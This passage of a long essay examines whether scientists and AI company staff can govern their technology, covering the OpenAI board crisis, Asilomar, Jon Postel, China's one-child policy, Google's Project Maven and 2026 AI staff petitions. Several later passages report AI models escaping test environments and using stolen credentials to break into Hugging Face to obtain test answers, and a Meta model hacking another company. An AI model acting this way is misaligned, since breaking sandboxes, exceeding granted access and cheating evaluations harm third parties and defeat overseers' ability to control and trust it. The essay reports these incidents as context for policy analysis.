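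Sutskever now describes the process as "rushed" and attributes this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". Inexperience probably contributed, but he had been considering the removal for a year, so he can't blame all of the haste on his colleagues.

The structural explanation starts with Microsoft's offer, which Toner testified "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Until then, the directors might have hoped that the staff would calm down and accept a new chief executive. Now they could expect to be left in charge of an empty company while its former staff built the same technology at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them. No speech by Sutskever could have changed the fact that Microsoft had $25 billion to spend and depended on OpenAI's work. Even if Microsoft had done nothing, Altman could have started a new company or joined a competitor,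 which Nadella said he was trying to prevent.

But Microsoft's offer was a reaction to a revolt that had already begun. Employees were threatening to resign before Nadella announced on Sunday night that Microsoft would hire them, and he said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". He wanted a stable OpenAI that kept supplying Microsoft with models. If he had received a clear explanation on Friday, and seen Murati running the company with most of her staff still at work, he would have had little reason to spend $25 billion on recreating it. The offer became decisive because the directors had already lost the staff's support, so it would not necessarily have defeated every board.

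It is harder to say whether they could have kept the staff. Murati had supplied most of the complaints about Altman, and she still wanted him to stay. If the evidence didn't persuade its main source, it might not have persuaded 700 people who liked Altman and stood to make a fortune under him. But she was testifying about a week when the company was collapsing, and she might have judged the matter differently a month earlier, with a proper plan in front of her.

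A better-prepared board might have had about an even chance of removing Altman for good. That is far better than Szilard's chance of stopping the bomb, but not quite enough to show that naivety caused the board's defeat.

A less ambitious plan would probably have worked. The directors who dismissed Altman held four of the board's six votes. They could have ordered an outside investigation and added a few experienced directors before deciding anything about him. Altman would have fought this, but hundreds of employees probably wouldn't have threatened to resign over an investigation. OpenAI did eventually hire a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate the dismissal, but only after the directors' attempt to remove him had failed. Naivety does seem to explain why they didn't achieve this smaller aim.

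The episode doesn't show that scientists are more politically naive than other people. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman weren't technical staff, and one of those three was a policy researcher. They made the same mistakes as Sutskever or failed to stop him making them. Nadella, who handled the five days better than anyone, trained as an engineer.

### Sutskever on who will run AGI

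Near the end of the deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever who will be in charge of AGI. He answered that, with very few exceptions, it would most likely be someone "very good with the way of power", and that choosing that person would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". His only argument was that the world seemed to work this way, and he had himself lost a contest with Altman, who fits the description. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone people would call a saint to get the job, and he said it was worth trying.

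## What happened when technical experts did set the rules

Sutskever and his fellow directors lost control of OpenAI within five days, so nobody found out how well they would have governed it. Three older cases show what technical experts did when they had more influence. Molecular biologists wrote the first safety rules for gene splicing in 1975. The computer scientist Jon Postel managed the internet's naming system until 1998, largely on his own judgement. In 1980, the missile scientist Song Jian helped persuade China's leaders to limit most couples to one child. The biologists and Postel governed fairly well. Song was probably the most politically skilled of them, but his policy caused enormous suffering.

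### The pause on gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He might then have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan through one of Berg's students and telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and put off the part involving *E. coli*. Fredrickson (1991) tells the story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, so he is partly judging his own agency's work.

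Pollack had reason to worry, because many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous germs. People in their laboratories sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

By 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had a fairly easy way to join genes from different sources and copy them in bacteria. Alarmed colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Paul Berg, who gathered a small group for a day in April 1974. In July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host.

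Berg handled the politics well. Cohen, who wasn't in the group, feared that the letter would single out his research and threatened to write a rival one, so Berg invited him to sign. The Academy's president didn't want the letter to look like a private note from a few worried scientists, so the group agreed to become an official Academy committee before publishing it. Researchers largely complied with the pause, although no law required it.

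### The rules written at Asilomar

The letter had also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, including 21 from the news media. Nearly all the rest were scientists who did this kind of research or knew something useful about its hazards.

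The experts didn't always know enough. When one panel presented its safety proposals, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked for a show of hands from members who had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics. The panel sheepishly admitted they had too little experience, and Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained what might happen if somebody got hurt. One suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with the final say over gene splicing. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the rules themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a draft, and Berg put it to a vote the next day. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, who objected that he hadn't seen the final wording, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

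The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out four levels, each adding to the one before:

| Level | Expected danger | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
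| Low | A new kind of organism, but unlikely to be more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth; staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; air pressure kept low so that air flows in; weakened organisms |
| High | Possibly severe disease or disruption | Air locks; showers on leaving; treated air and waste; rigorously tested weakened organisms |

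Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, urged his colleagues to breed bacteria and viruses that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. Some participants designed one such organism overnight. The statement also ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying genes for toxins or splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The day after the meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted the provisional version as interim rules for every laboratory with federal support. This was about seven months after Berg's letter, which is very fast for a safety rule. The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. The scientists had said that the rules should start strict and change as people learned more. In 1977 experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and NIH substantially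 relaxed the rules at the end of 1978. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) treats the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

It's hard to know how much harm the rules prevented, because none of the feared accidents had happened by the time Fredrickson wrote. He thought people should ignore the absence of accidents when judging Asilomar, and he was right, since there would have been none whether the rules worked or were unnecessary. The scientists can still take credit for acting cautiously on what they knew.

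### What the biologists left out

Susan Wright, a historian who wrote a book on the politics of early genetic engineering, called Asilomar "an inherently political event" in an email quoted by Biosafety Now, a campaign group she belongs to. She argues that the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision to have NIH develop voluntary controls, so Berg and his fellow organisers had to exclude larger questions about military, industrial and medical uses.

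Berg's words partly support her. He later wrote that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", according to *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer, a participant, complained that same year that nobody at the meeting had explicitly considered the broader social or ethical implications, as quoted by Inf'OGM (2025).

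The organisers excluded biological weapons from discussion at Asilomar, arguing that a 1972 treaty already dealt with them. But the Soviet Union was planning to use gene splicing in a secret weapons programme, and some of the Soviet scientists at the meeting hid their connections to it. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) recounts this in its summary of Matthew Cobb's *Nature* article *Money and murder* (2025). Discussing weapons wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme, but it might have made the other participants less trusting.

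Cohen and Boyer's universities had applied for a patent on gene splicing in 1974. One of the organisers, who was also at Stanford, found out but kept quiet because people might have concluded that the meeting's real purpose was to end the pause so the inventors could get rich. The patent eventually brought in about $255 million for the two universities and the inventors. The participants should have known about the application when they listened to Cohen and Boyer. But the financial interest doesn't show that the safety rules were bad, and an expectation of royalties can't explain why scientists with no share in the patent voted for them.

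Outsiders had little influence on the rules. A group of Boston-area biologists sent an open letter saying that their profession couldn't regulate the research wisely on its own. The Asilomar organisers handed out copies but held no formal discussion of it. Later, at an NIH hearing on the guidelines, the geneticist Roy Curtiss warned that researchers might appear to have a vested interest and suggested consulting people from outside science. NIH still published rules much like those the scientific experts had recommended, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The historian Sheldon Krimsky thought the organisers could have invited specialists in infectious disease and groups concerned with workers' health, though he admitted they might then have lost control of the agenda.

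Scientists also fought attempts to replace the guidelines with laws. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how Watson came to regret supporting the pause and campaigned against legislation. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but the governor vetoed it after furious lobbying by biologists such as Norton Zinder, another 1974 signatory. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill to create a national commission for biology, similar to the one for atomic energy. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the bill died in a House committee, partly because the committee's chair and a subcommittee chair disliked each other. Berg's generation was fairly shrewd, but it was also lucky that its opponents were divided.

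Because these bills were defeated, companies that took no federal money still didn't have to follow the NIH guidelines. Local governments partly filled this gap. Besides the board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Issues in Science and Technology lists civic groups in Ann Arbor, Madison, Princeton, Berkeley and other places that debated the guidelines instead of simply adopting them. In Britain, trade unionists representing laboratory workers sat on the official advisory group. The biologists had written a good first draft of the rules, but other people soon joined them in governing the technology.

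### The meeting of 2025

*A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark 2025) describes the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, which about 300 people attended. The organisers wanted a wider range of participants than in 1975, so they invited social scientists, artists, regulators and 60 younger "next-generation leaders" as well as biologists. Luis Campos, a historian who led the planning, told them that people remember the 1975 meeting as responsible self-government, as a needless interruption of research, or as an elite's attempt to avoid regulation. The biologists' conduct fits the first and third descriptions, since people can behave responsibly in order to keep others from regulating them.

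Over the three months after the meeting, participants drafted and endorsed 27 short statements, which they called entreaties, rather than a single joint one. One condemns biological weapons, a subject the organisers of the 1975 meeting had kept off the agenda, and another recommends safeguards for AI tools used in biology. Each needed the support of only 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. This limits their use to regulators, because the other 90% might disagree.

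Participants in the broader meeting found it harder to agree on anything, and the meeting didn't satisfy critics either. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that campaigners challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy while it was under way. One younger attendee complained afterwards that most participants effectively worked in biotechnology.

### Jon Postel and the root of the internet

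Every internet address depends on a short file called the root zone. It lists the computers that hold the names ending in .com, .uk and so on, so that other computers can find them. In early 1998 the company Network Solutions kept the master copy under a government contract. Twelve other root servers, run by universities, companies and public bodies, copied it.

Jon Postel had more influence over the root of the internet's naming system than anyone else. He had helped set up the first connection point of the ARPAnet, the internet's ancestor, in 1969. He ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) from an office at the University of Southern California, and IANA handled the naming system from the late 1980s (Internet Hall of Fame). He had a Defense Department contract, but no law required the operators of the root servers to do what he asked, and they did it because they trusted him.

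Postel used this trust modestly. He had to choose who would run each country's domain, for instance, and he avoided arguments about which places are countries by using a list from the International Organization for Standardization. By January 1998 there were about 30 million computers on the internet, and the naming system still worked.

Postel couldn't avoid the arguments about money. Network Solutions had a monopoly on registering names in .com and charged for each one. He and others backed a plan for seven new domains, with a registry that many companies could share. Meanwhile, the Clinton administration had put an adviser, Ira Magaziner, in charge of its own plan.

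On 28 January 1998, shortly before the government published that plan, Postel emailed the people who ran eight of the root servers and asked them to copy the root zone from his computer in California instead of from Network Solutions. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five servers switched, while Internet Hall of Fame says eight did. Internet users noticed nothing, because both computers held the same data.

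One operator told Network Solutions, and the news soon reached Magaziner. *Jon Postel's papers*, a message on an internet history mailing list, describes an angry telephone call between Magaziner, Postel and the university's lawyers around 30 January. Postel reversed the change. Another contributor to the list writes in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?* that getting him to do so took "a plain threat of coercion" from the government.

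People who knew Postel disagree about what he was trying to do. According to *DNS root redirection test*, also from the mailing list, he was checking that the internet could keep running if Network Solutions broke away. This is plausible, because the company's contract was due to end in March. But Magaziner said in a taped interview that Postel suggested the word "test" during their call to save face. The contributor who described the test also remembered that Postel seemed "frankly surprised" that Magaziner expected him to ask first. If so, Postel had badly misjudged the politics. He knew exactly whom the operators would obey, but he apparently hadn't considered how the redirection would look to a government about to publish its own plan for the same system.

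The engineers were upset. One of them, Antony (1998), wrote that the internet had gone "overnight" from "bottom-up cooperation to top-down diktat". *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) quotes a Network Solutions spokesman who said the episode raised a concern about who could authorise such changes. He had an obvious interest in the answer, but the question was fair, because millions of people depended on the root by then and hardly any of them had heard of Postel.

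### What the engineers kept and lost

That summer the government dropped most of the details of its plan and asked for a private nonprofit organisation to run the naming system. In response, Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, set up the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, or ICANN, that September. They drafted its bylaws and recruited its first directors. Postel was going to be its chief technical officer, but he died in October after heart surgery.

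The engineers kept much of their role. IANA moved into ICANN and kept doing much the same work. The organisations that ran the other root servers remained independent, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers, still wrote the technical standards. Postel had told the Los Angeles Times in February that the only workable plan was one that "essentially everyone agrees to". ICANN never got that much agreement, but Postel influenced much of its structure.

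The technical experts lost the authority to decide who could sell domain names and which new domains to create. Companies, trademark owners and governments gained formal ways to influence those decisions, and the Commerce Department had to approve every change to the root zone until 2016. In *Le grand coup d'État du DNS de 1998*, the French engineer Bortzmeyer (2010) wrote that Postel's failure clearly proved that the US government was stronger than the "mythical" internet community.

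Postel would probably have lost this authority even if he had been more diplomatic. In 2000 VeriSign agreed to buy Network Solutions for about $21 billion in shares. With that much money involved, people were going to sue each other over domain names, and no court would have accepted that an engineer could settle the matter because his colleagues respected him. Political skill may have made more difference to what came next, when Postel got the engineers a secure place in ICANN by helping to design it.

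### Song Jian and the one-child policy

China had nearly a billion people in the late 1970s, most of them very poor. Its new leader, Deng Xiaoping, wanted to raise incomes quickly, and he and his colleagues thought population growth was an obstacle. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who studied the subject for about twenty years, has argued that they got the idea of a one-child limit largely from a rocket scientist.

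Song Jian was an expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. He had trained in the Soviet Union and was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, a science adviser whom Mao had trusted (UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles*, 2010). In 1978 Song met two Dutch researchers whose work was connected with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome. The report used a computer model to forecast disaster if the world's population and industry kept growing. Song went home and began building a model of China.

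The basic calculation was ordinary demography. Each year everybody gets a year older, people die at rates that depend on their age, and the number of births depends on how many women are of childbearing age and how many children they have. Song treated the number of children per woman as a control, like the fins on a missile. He could then work backwards from the population he wanted to the number of children each woman should have.

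His most frightening projection assumed that Chinese women would keep having three children each, as they had in 1975. China would then have more than four billion people by 2080. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If women have three, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the last, and the number of births roughly quadruples after four generations.

But the birth rate was already falling fast. Chinese women had nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1978. Song's own group put the 1978 figure at 2.3 and projected that, at that rate, China would have only about two billion people in 2080. The four-billion figure assumed that the birth rate would return to an earlier, higher level and stay there for a century. Holding a birth rate constant is a standard way to show what that rate implies, but it makes a poor forecast.

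Song also calculated an ideal population for China of 700 million, according to Wikipedia Deep Dive's *One-child policy*. With one child per couple, the projected population would peak at a little over one billion and then fall below 400 million by 2080. Song could calculate how to reach 700 million, but mathematics couldn't show that it was the right target, because that depended on guesses about how much food, water and industry China would have a hundred years later, and on what standard of living people ought to want.

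### How he won, and how much he mattered

Song was very persuasive. Marketplace (2010), summarising Greenhalgh's book, reports that top leaders trusted him as a member of the defence establishment and that he "wowed" important meetings with computer projections. Other specialists argued against a strict one-child limit. But China had suppressed the study of population for about two decades, and these specialists lacked his computers and prestige. Law & Liberty adds that Song and his associates had come safely through the Cultural Revolution.

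In September 1980 the Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child, so that the population would stay below 1.2 billion until the end of the century. Officials then enforced the limit with fines, pressure and often force, and in 1983 alone doctors carried out about 20 million sterilisations. Many parents wanted a son, and by the early 2000s nearly 120 boys were born for every 100 girls. Song's model did not account for parents who preferred sons, officials with quotas to fill or old people who would need children to look after them.

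In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy*, Greenhalgh (2003) argued that the core ideas of China's one-child policy came from Western science, although Americans usually blamed communist repression. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) says that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was "the only way out". University of California Press, which published her book *Just One Child*, goes further and says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" the policy.

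Saying that Song hijacked China's population policy overstates his role. The party had promoted smaller families for most of the 1970s, and by 1978 it was telling couples that one child was best and two the most they should have. In June 1979 Chen Yun, one of the most senior leaders, called for a stricter rule allowing only one. Song's projections didn't reach the leadership until around the end of that year. Deng had also long wanted slower population growth, though Salvo's *China Bound* notes that he never publicly committed himself to a one-child policy. Leaders who already wanted something drastic may have welcomed a scientist who told them it was necessary. The party sent officials into villages, which Song had no power to do, and it kept the policy for decades after he made his case.

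Greenhalgh is still convincing on the narrower point that Song's figures gave the leaders, whom she describes as stuck, a reason to choose the most extreme option. Without him, China would probably have had a harsh population policy anyway, but it might well have allowed two children. One of his opponents, Liang Zhongtang, later got permission to try a two-child rule in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province. From 1985, couples there could have two children if they married late and waited between births. The county's population grew more slowly than China's as a whole. That is only one county, but it suggests that a gentler rule could have achieved much of what Song wanted.

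Song had most of the political skills that Szilard lacked in the summer of 1945. He knew who made the decision, had a patron they respected, and gave them a simple answer when they wanted one. The policy lasted 35 years, but his foresight was poor, and his political skill helped spread the error. Lindemann's bombing estimate did harm in much the same way.

### Why the biologists and the engineers did better

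The scientists at Asilomar were mostly writing rules for themselves. Berg gave up an experiment of his own before he asked anyone else to, and the participants had to explain the restrictions to their staff. The people who ran the root servers also had to live with whatever Postel asked them to do. Laboratory neighbours and internet users had no vote, but they wanted much the same safety and reliability as the experts, since biologists don't want to catch a new disease either. Song's policy, however, applied to hundreds of millions of couples, who wanted something very different from what he wanted for them.

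Both groups were also small. Only a handful of laboratories could do the disputed experiments in 1975, and Postel had a dozen root servers to manage. Informal rules work much less well when anybody can ignore them. Rice University describes a recent example from AI. The developers of Evo 2 deliberately left viruses that infect humans out of the genetic data used to train the model. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the data back and posted the new version online.

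Money mattered less at Asilomar than it would a few years later, though the patent shows that it already played some part. The South Seattle Emerald doubts that anyone could repeat the meeting now, because nearly every participant would have a financial stake in the outcome. Postel's authority was challenged only a few years after .com names became valuable. Frontier AI companies are few enough for their researchers to meet in one room and agree on safety rules, as the biologists did, but many of those researchers already own shares whose value could depend on the rules.

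Finally, other people could correct the biologists and the engineers. NIH could cut off a laboratory's grants, city councils could demand stricter rules, and the US government could tell Postel to stop. Such people make mistakes too, and Magaziner's officials reportedly didn't understand the naming system very well. But Song's critics had no court, election or free press to turn to once the leaders had decided. The biologists loosened their rules within four years, after experiments showed that the danger was smaller than they had feared. In its open letter of 1980, the party had suggested that a different policy might be possible in thirty years. By 2010 Yicheng had been allowing two children for 25 years, but the leaders didn't let everyone else do the same until 2015.

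## Whether pressure from AI company staff changes what the companies do

The biologists who met at Asilomar could keep their own rules by not doing certain experiments. If an AI researcher refuses to work on a model she thinks is dangerous, a colleague will probably finish it, so she has to persuade the company. Her main leverage is that she could leave. Curi reports that competition for talent in 2025 pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people.

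That is a good reason to expect staff pressure to work, but showing that it has worked is harder. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Legislators were drafting bills, the public was uneasy, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Any of these could have led executives to make concessions without pressure from staff. Companies may also withdraw a concession once the staff who demanded it lose interest or lose their jobs.

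### Google's weapons pledge

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use machine learning to find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. Most Google employees heard about it only in early 2018. By April, about 3,000 of them had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the number later reached roughly 4,000. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to cancel the contract and promise publicly that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned.

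Staff got much of what they wanted. In June Google told them that it would let the contract lapse the following March. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. Google would still help armed forces with things like cybersecurity and training.

It is hard to see what besides the protest could have led Google to give up Maven in June 2018. No accident had happened, and Congress wasn't threatening Google over the project. Managers also had a commercial reason to continue, because emails that reporters obtained suggested that Google hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year. But the staff were asking for something that Google could give up easily. The first contract was worth only about $9 million to Google, and Fei-Fei Li, a senior AI scientist in its cloud business, had warned colleagues in 2017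 that publicity about AI weapons could hurt the company.

For a while, the pledge did limit which contracts Google pursued. In October 2018 it withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security approvals the Pentagon required, so it might have lost anyway. The protesters had changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

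Google gradually returned to military work. In December 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud programme, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month around 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking their leaders to end military contracts, but the contracts continued. Google deleted the weapons pledge in February 2025, and that December the Pentagon launched a new AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as its first model.

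Google employees signed the February 2026 open letter urging their leaders to refuse the two military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. Two months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

Google's pledge had lasted six years and eight months. It was only published on the company's website, so Pichai could change it without any outsider's consent. Staff could have defended it in 2025 only if they were as angry and as hard to replace as the staff of 2018, and they probably weren't. Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and layoffs tend to make employees more cautious about signing petitions. ChatGPT had also frightened Google's managers, and other AI companies were already taking defence work.

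Even a shrewder demand, such as an outside body that had to approve any change to the pledge, might not have saved it. DeepMind's founders, who were in a far stronger position than people signing a letter, made a ban on weapons work a condition of selling their company, and that ban didn't last either. Google's staff won in 2018 partly because the contract was small, and by 2025 the company had much more to gain from military work.

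### A statement that executives could sign

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need to buy time, but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together didn't exist.

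The signatories asked only that the US government support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools might include ways to check that a competitor has slowed down. Some experts compare this to nuclear arms control, where each side inspects the other, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

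The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch and soon grew to 1,171 and then to 1,224, the number Semafor reported. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

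This makes it an odd example of staff pressure, because Anthropic's endorsement was not a concession. Its chief executive signed the document, so he can hardly have needed persuading, and Nolan notes that Anthropic had argued in research published in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development.

Staff pressure might have led OpenAI to endorse the statement. By one count, 394 of its employees signed, about a third of the total. But the statement came just after the worst security incident in the company's history. Two of its models had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the answers to a test they were taking. On a podcast, Sam Altman called this "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", Semafor reported. He might have backed the statement even if far fewer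 of his staff had signed it.

Endorsing it was also easy, because the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause". In a personal comment, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went a little further than the joint request. He wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

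The signatories showed political awareness by taking the problem of competition to a government that could in principle bind every American company at once. But they named no agency, budget or deadline. Szilard softened his second petition in 1945 to win more signatures, and *Pacing the Frontier* may be vague for the same reason. The drawback is that a government can more easily praise a vague request and then ignore it.

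Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took the opposite side. In a Wall Street Journal column published the same day, he argued that the benefits of spreading AI widely outweighed the risks "by quite a margin", and that even a government review of 30 or 60 days was a meaningful delay in such a fast-moving field (summarised in Quartz, 2026). In August he published a long essay calling the concentration of power the biggest risk from AI. Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

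Zuckerberg has a point that a few companies controlling the pace of AI would be very powerful. He also has a financial interest, because Meta expected to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects that year. Meta's chief scientist, a vice president for AI research and the director of alignment and risk had all signed the statement he was in effect arguing against, but Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of Meta's votes, evidently didn't feel obliged to agree with them.

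### What Washington did next

Some of what the government did after July had nothing to do with the statement. President Trump had already ordered officials in June to design a process for reviewing powerful models before release, and the White House went over the result with the main companies on 4 August. The process was voluntary, and the administration didn't plan to publish it, so the public couldn't learn which models it covered (Fortune (2026)). A week later, 51 House Democrats signed letters demanding that OpenAI and Anthropic explain how their agents had escaped, and called for hearings (Stanciuc (2026)). They were reacting to the break-ins, which would have alarmed Congress even if no employee had signed the statement.

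The idea of pacing did spread. By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made commitments about a possible slowdown, which the Atlantic Council assessed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). That month, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to discuss pacing. On 14 September, Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, later that month, but the two governments still differed over AI afterwards, according to Crilly (2026) in *White House report card*.

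On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on AI standards. Zuckerberg, who was at the White House, described internal risk reviews and outside auditors. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, called the commitments voluntary, while Trump called them "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other." Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that the accord's scope and enforcement were unclear. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

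The accord does more than the administration seemed willing to accept two weeks earlier. But *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort to build tools for slowing down, and the accord instead provides for audits inside American companies. Auditors might help verify a slowdown if governments ever agreed on one. Until then, the companies can follow every part of the accord that Zuckerberg described and still develop AI as fast as they like.

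### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

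Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and its employees must stay for six before any of their equity vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*. People often accuse AI companies of using talk of doom as advertising, but it is much harder to accuse someone who has just given up his shares. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which would be a reason for suspicion if he had criticised only Anthropic, but he criticised both companies. Owning that equity also means he could better afford to give up his Anthropic shares than a colleague whose savings were all in one company.

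He didn't expose any misconduct. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what it would do later, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. He gave the public good reason to believe he was sincere, but people still had to judge for themselves whether his forecast was right.

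When Coxon left Anthropic, several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns. Hirschman would have expected his departure to reduce dissent inside the company, because the people who care most tend to go first. The endorsements made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee and gave Anthropic a reason to think that others might follow.

Politicians reacted quickly. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the resignation united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. This was a small achievement, as Senate Republicans blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills the same month. Coxon was also due to testify on 5 October, alongside representatives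 of large AI companies, at a hearing of the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

His effect on Anthropic is less clear. Within a week of his posts, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were making commitments about slowing down and letting in outside evaluators. The timing suggests that he had some effect. But Anthropic had already said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and both companies had to answer for a summer of break-ins. He may mostly have affected the timing of promises that they were going to make anyway.

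Those promises haven't visibly slowed anything yet. In October METR found Anthropic still accelerating, although a few weeks is too soon to expect a company to change direction. The evaluators' access is a more definite gain, and it helps people judge whether Coxon's fears are coming true.

### State bills and a cancelled donation

OpenAI changed its politics more visibly than Anthropic did. It had resisted regulation and, by Curi's account, opposed candidates who supported regulation. In 2026 it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

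Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push the company in this direction. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that there was plenty of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately came from "what we're seeing in our own technology and how quickly its capabilities are advancing". Both sides have an interest in their own account, since employees would like the credit and a company would not want lawmakers to think its staff can overrule it.

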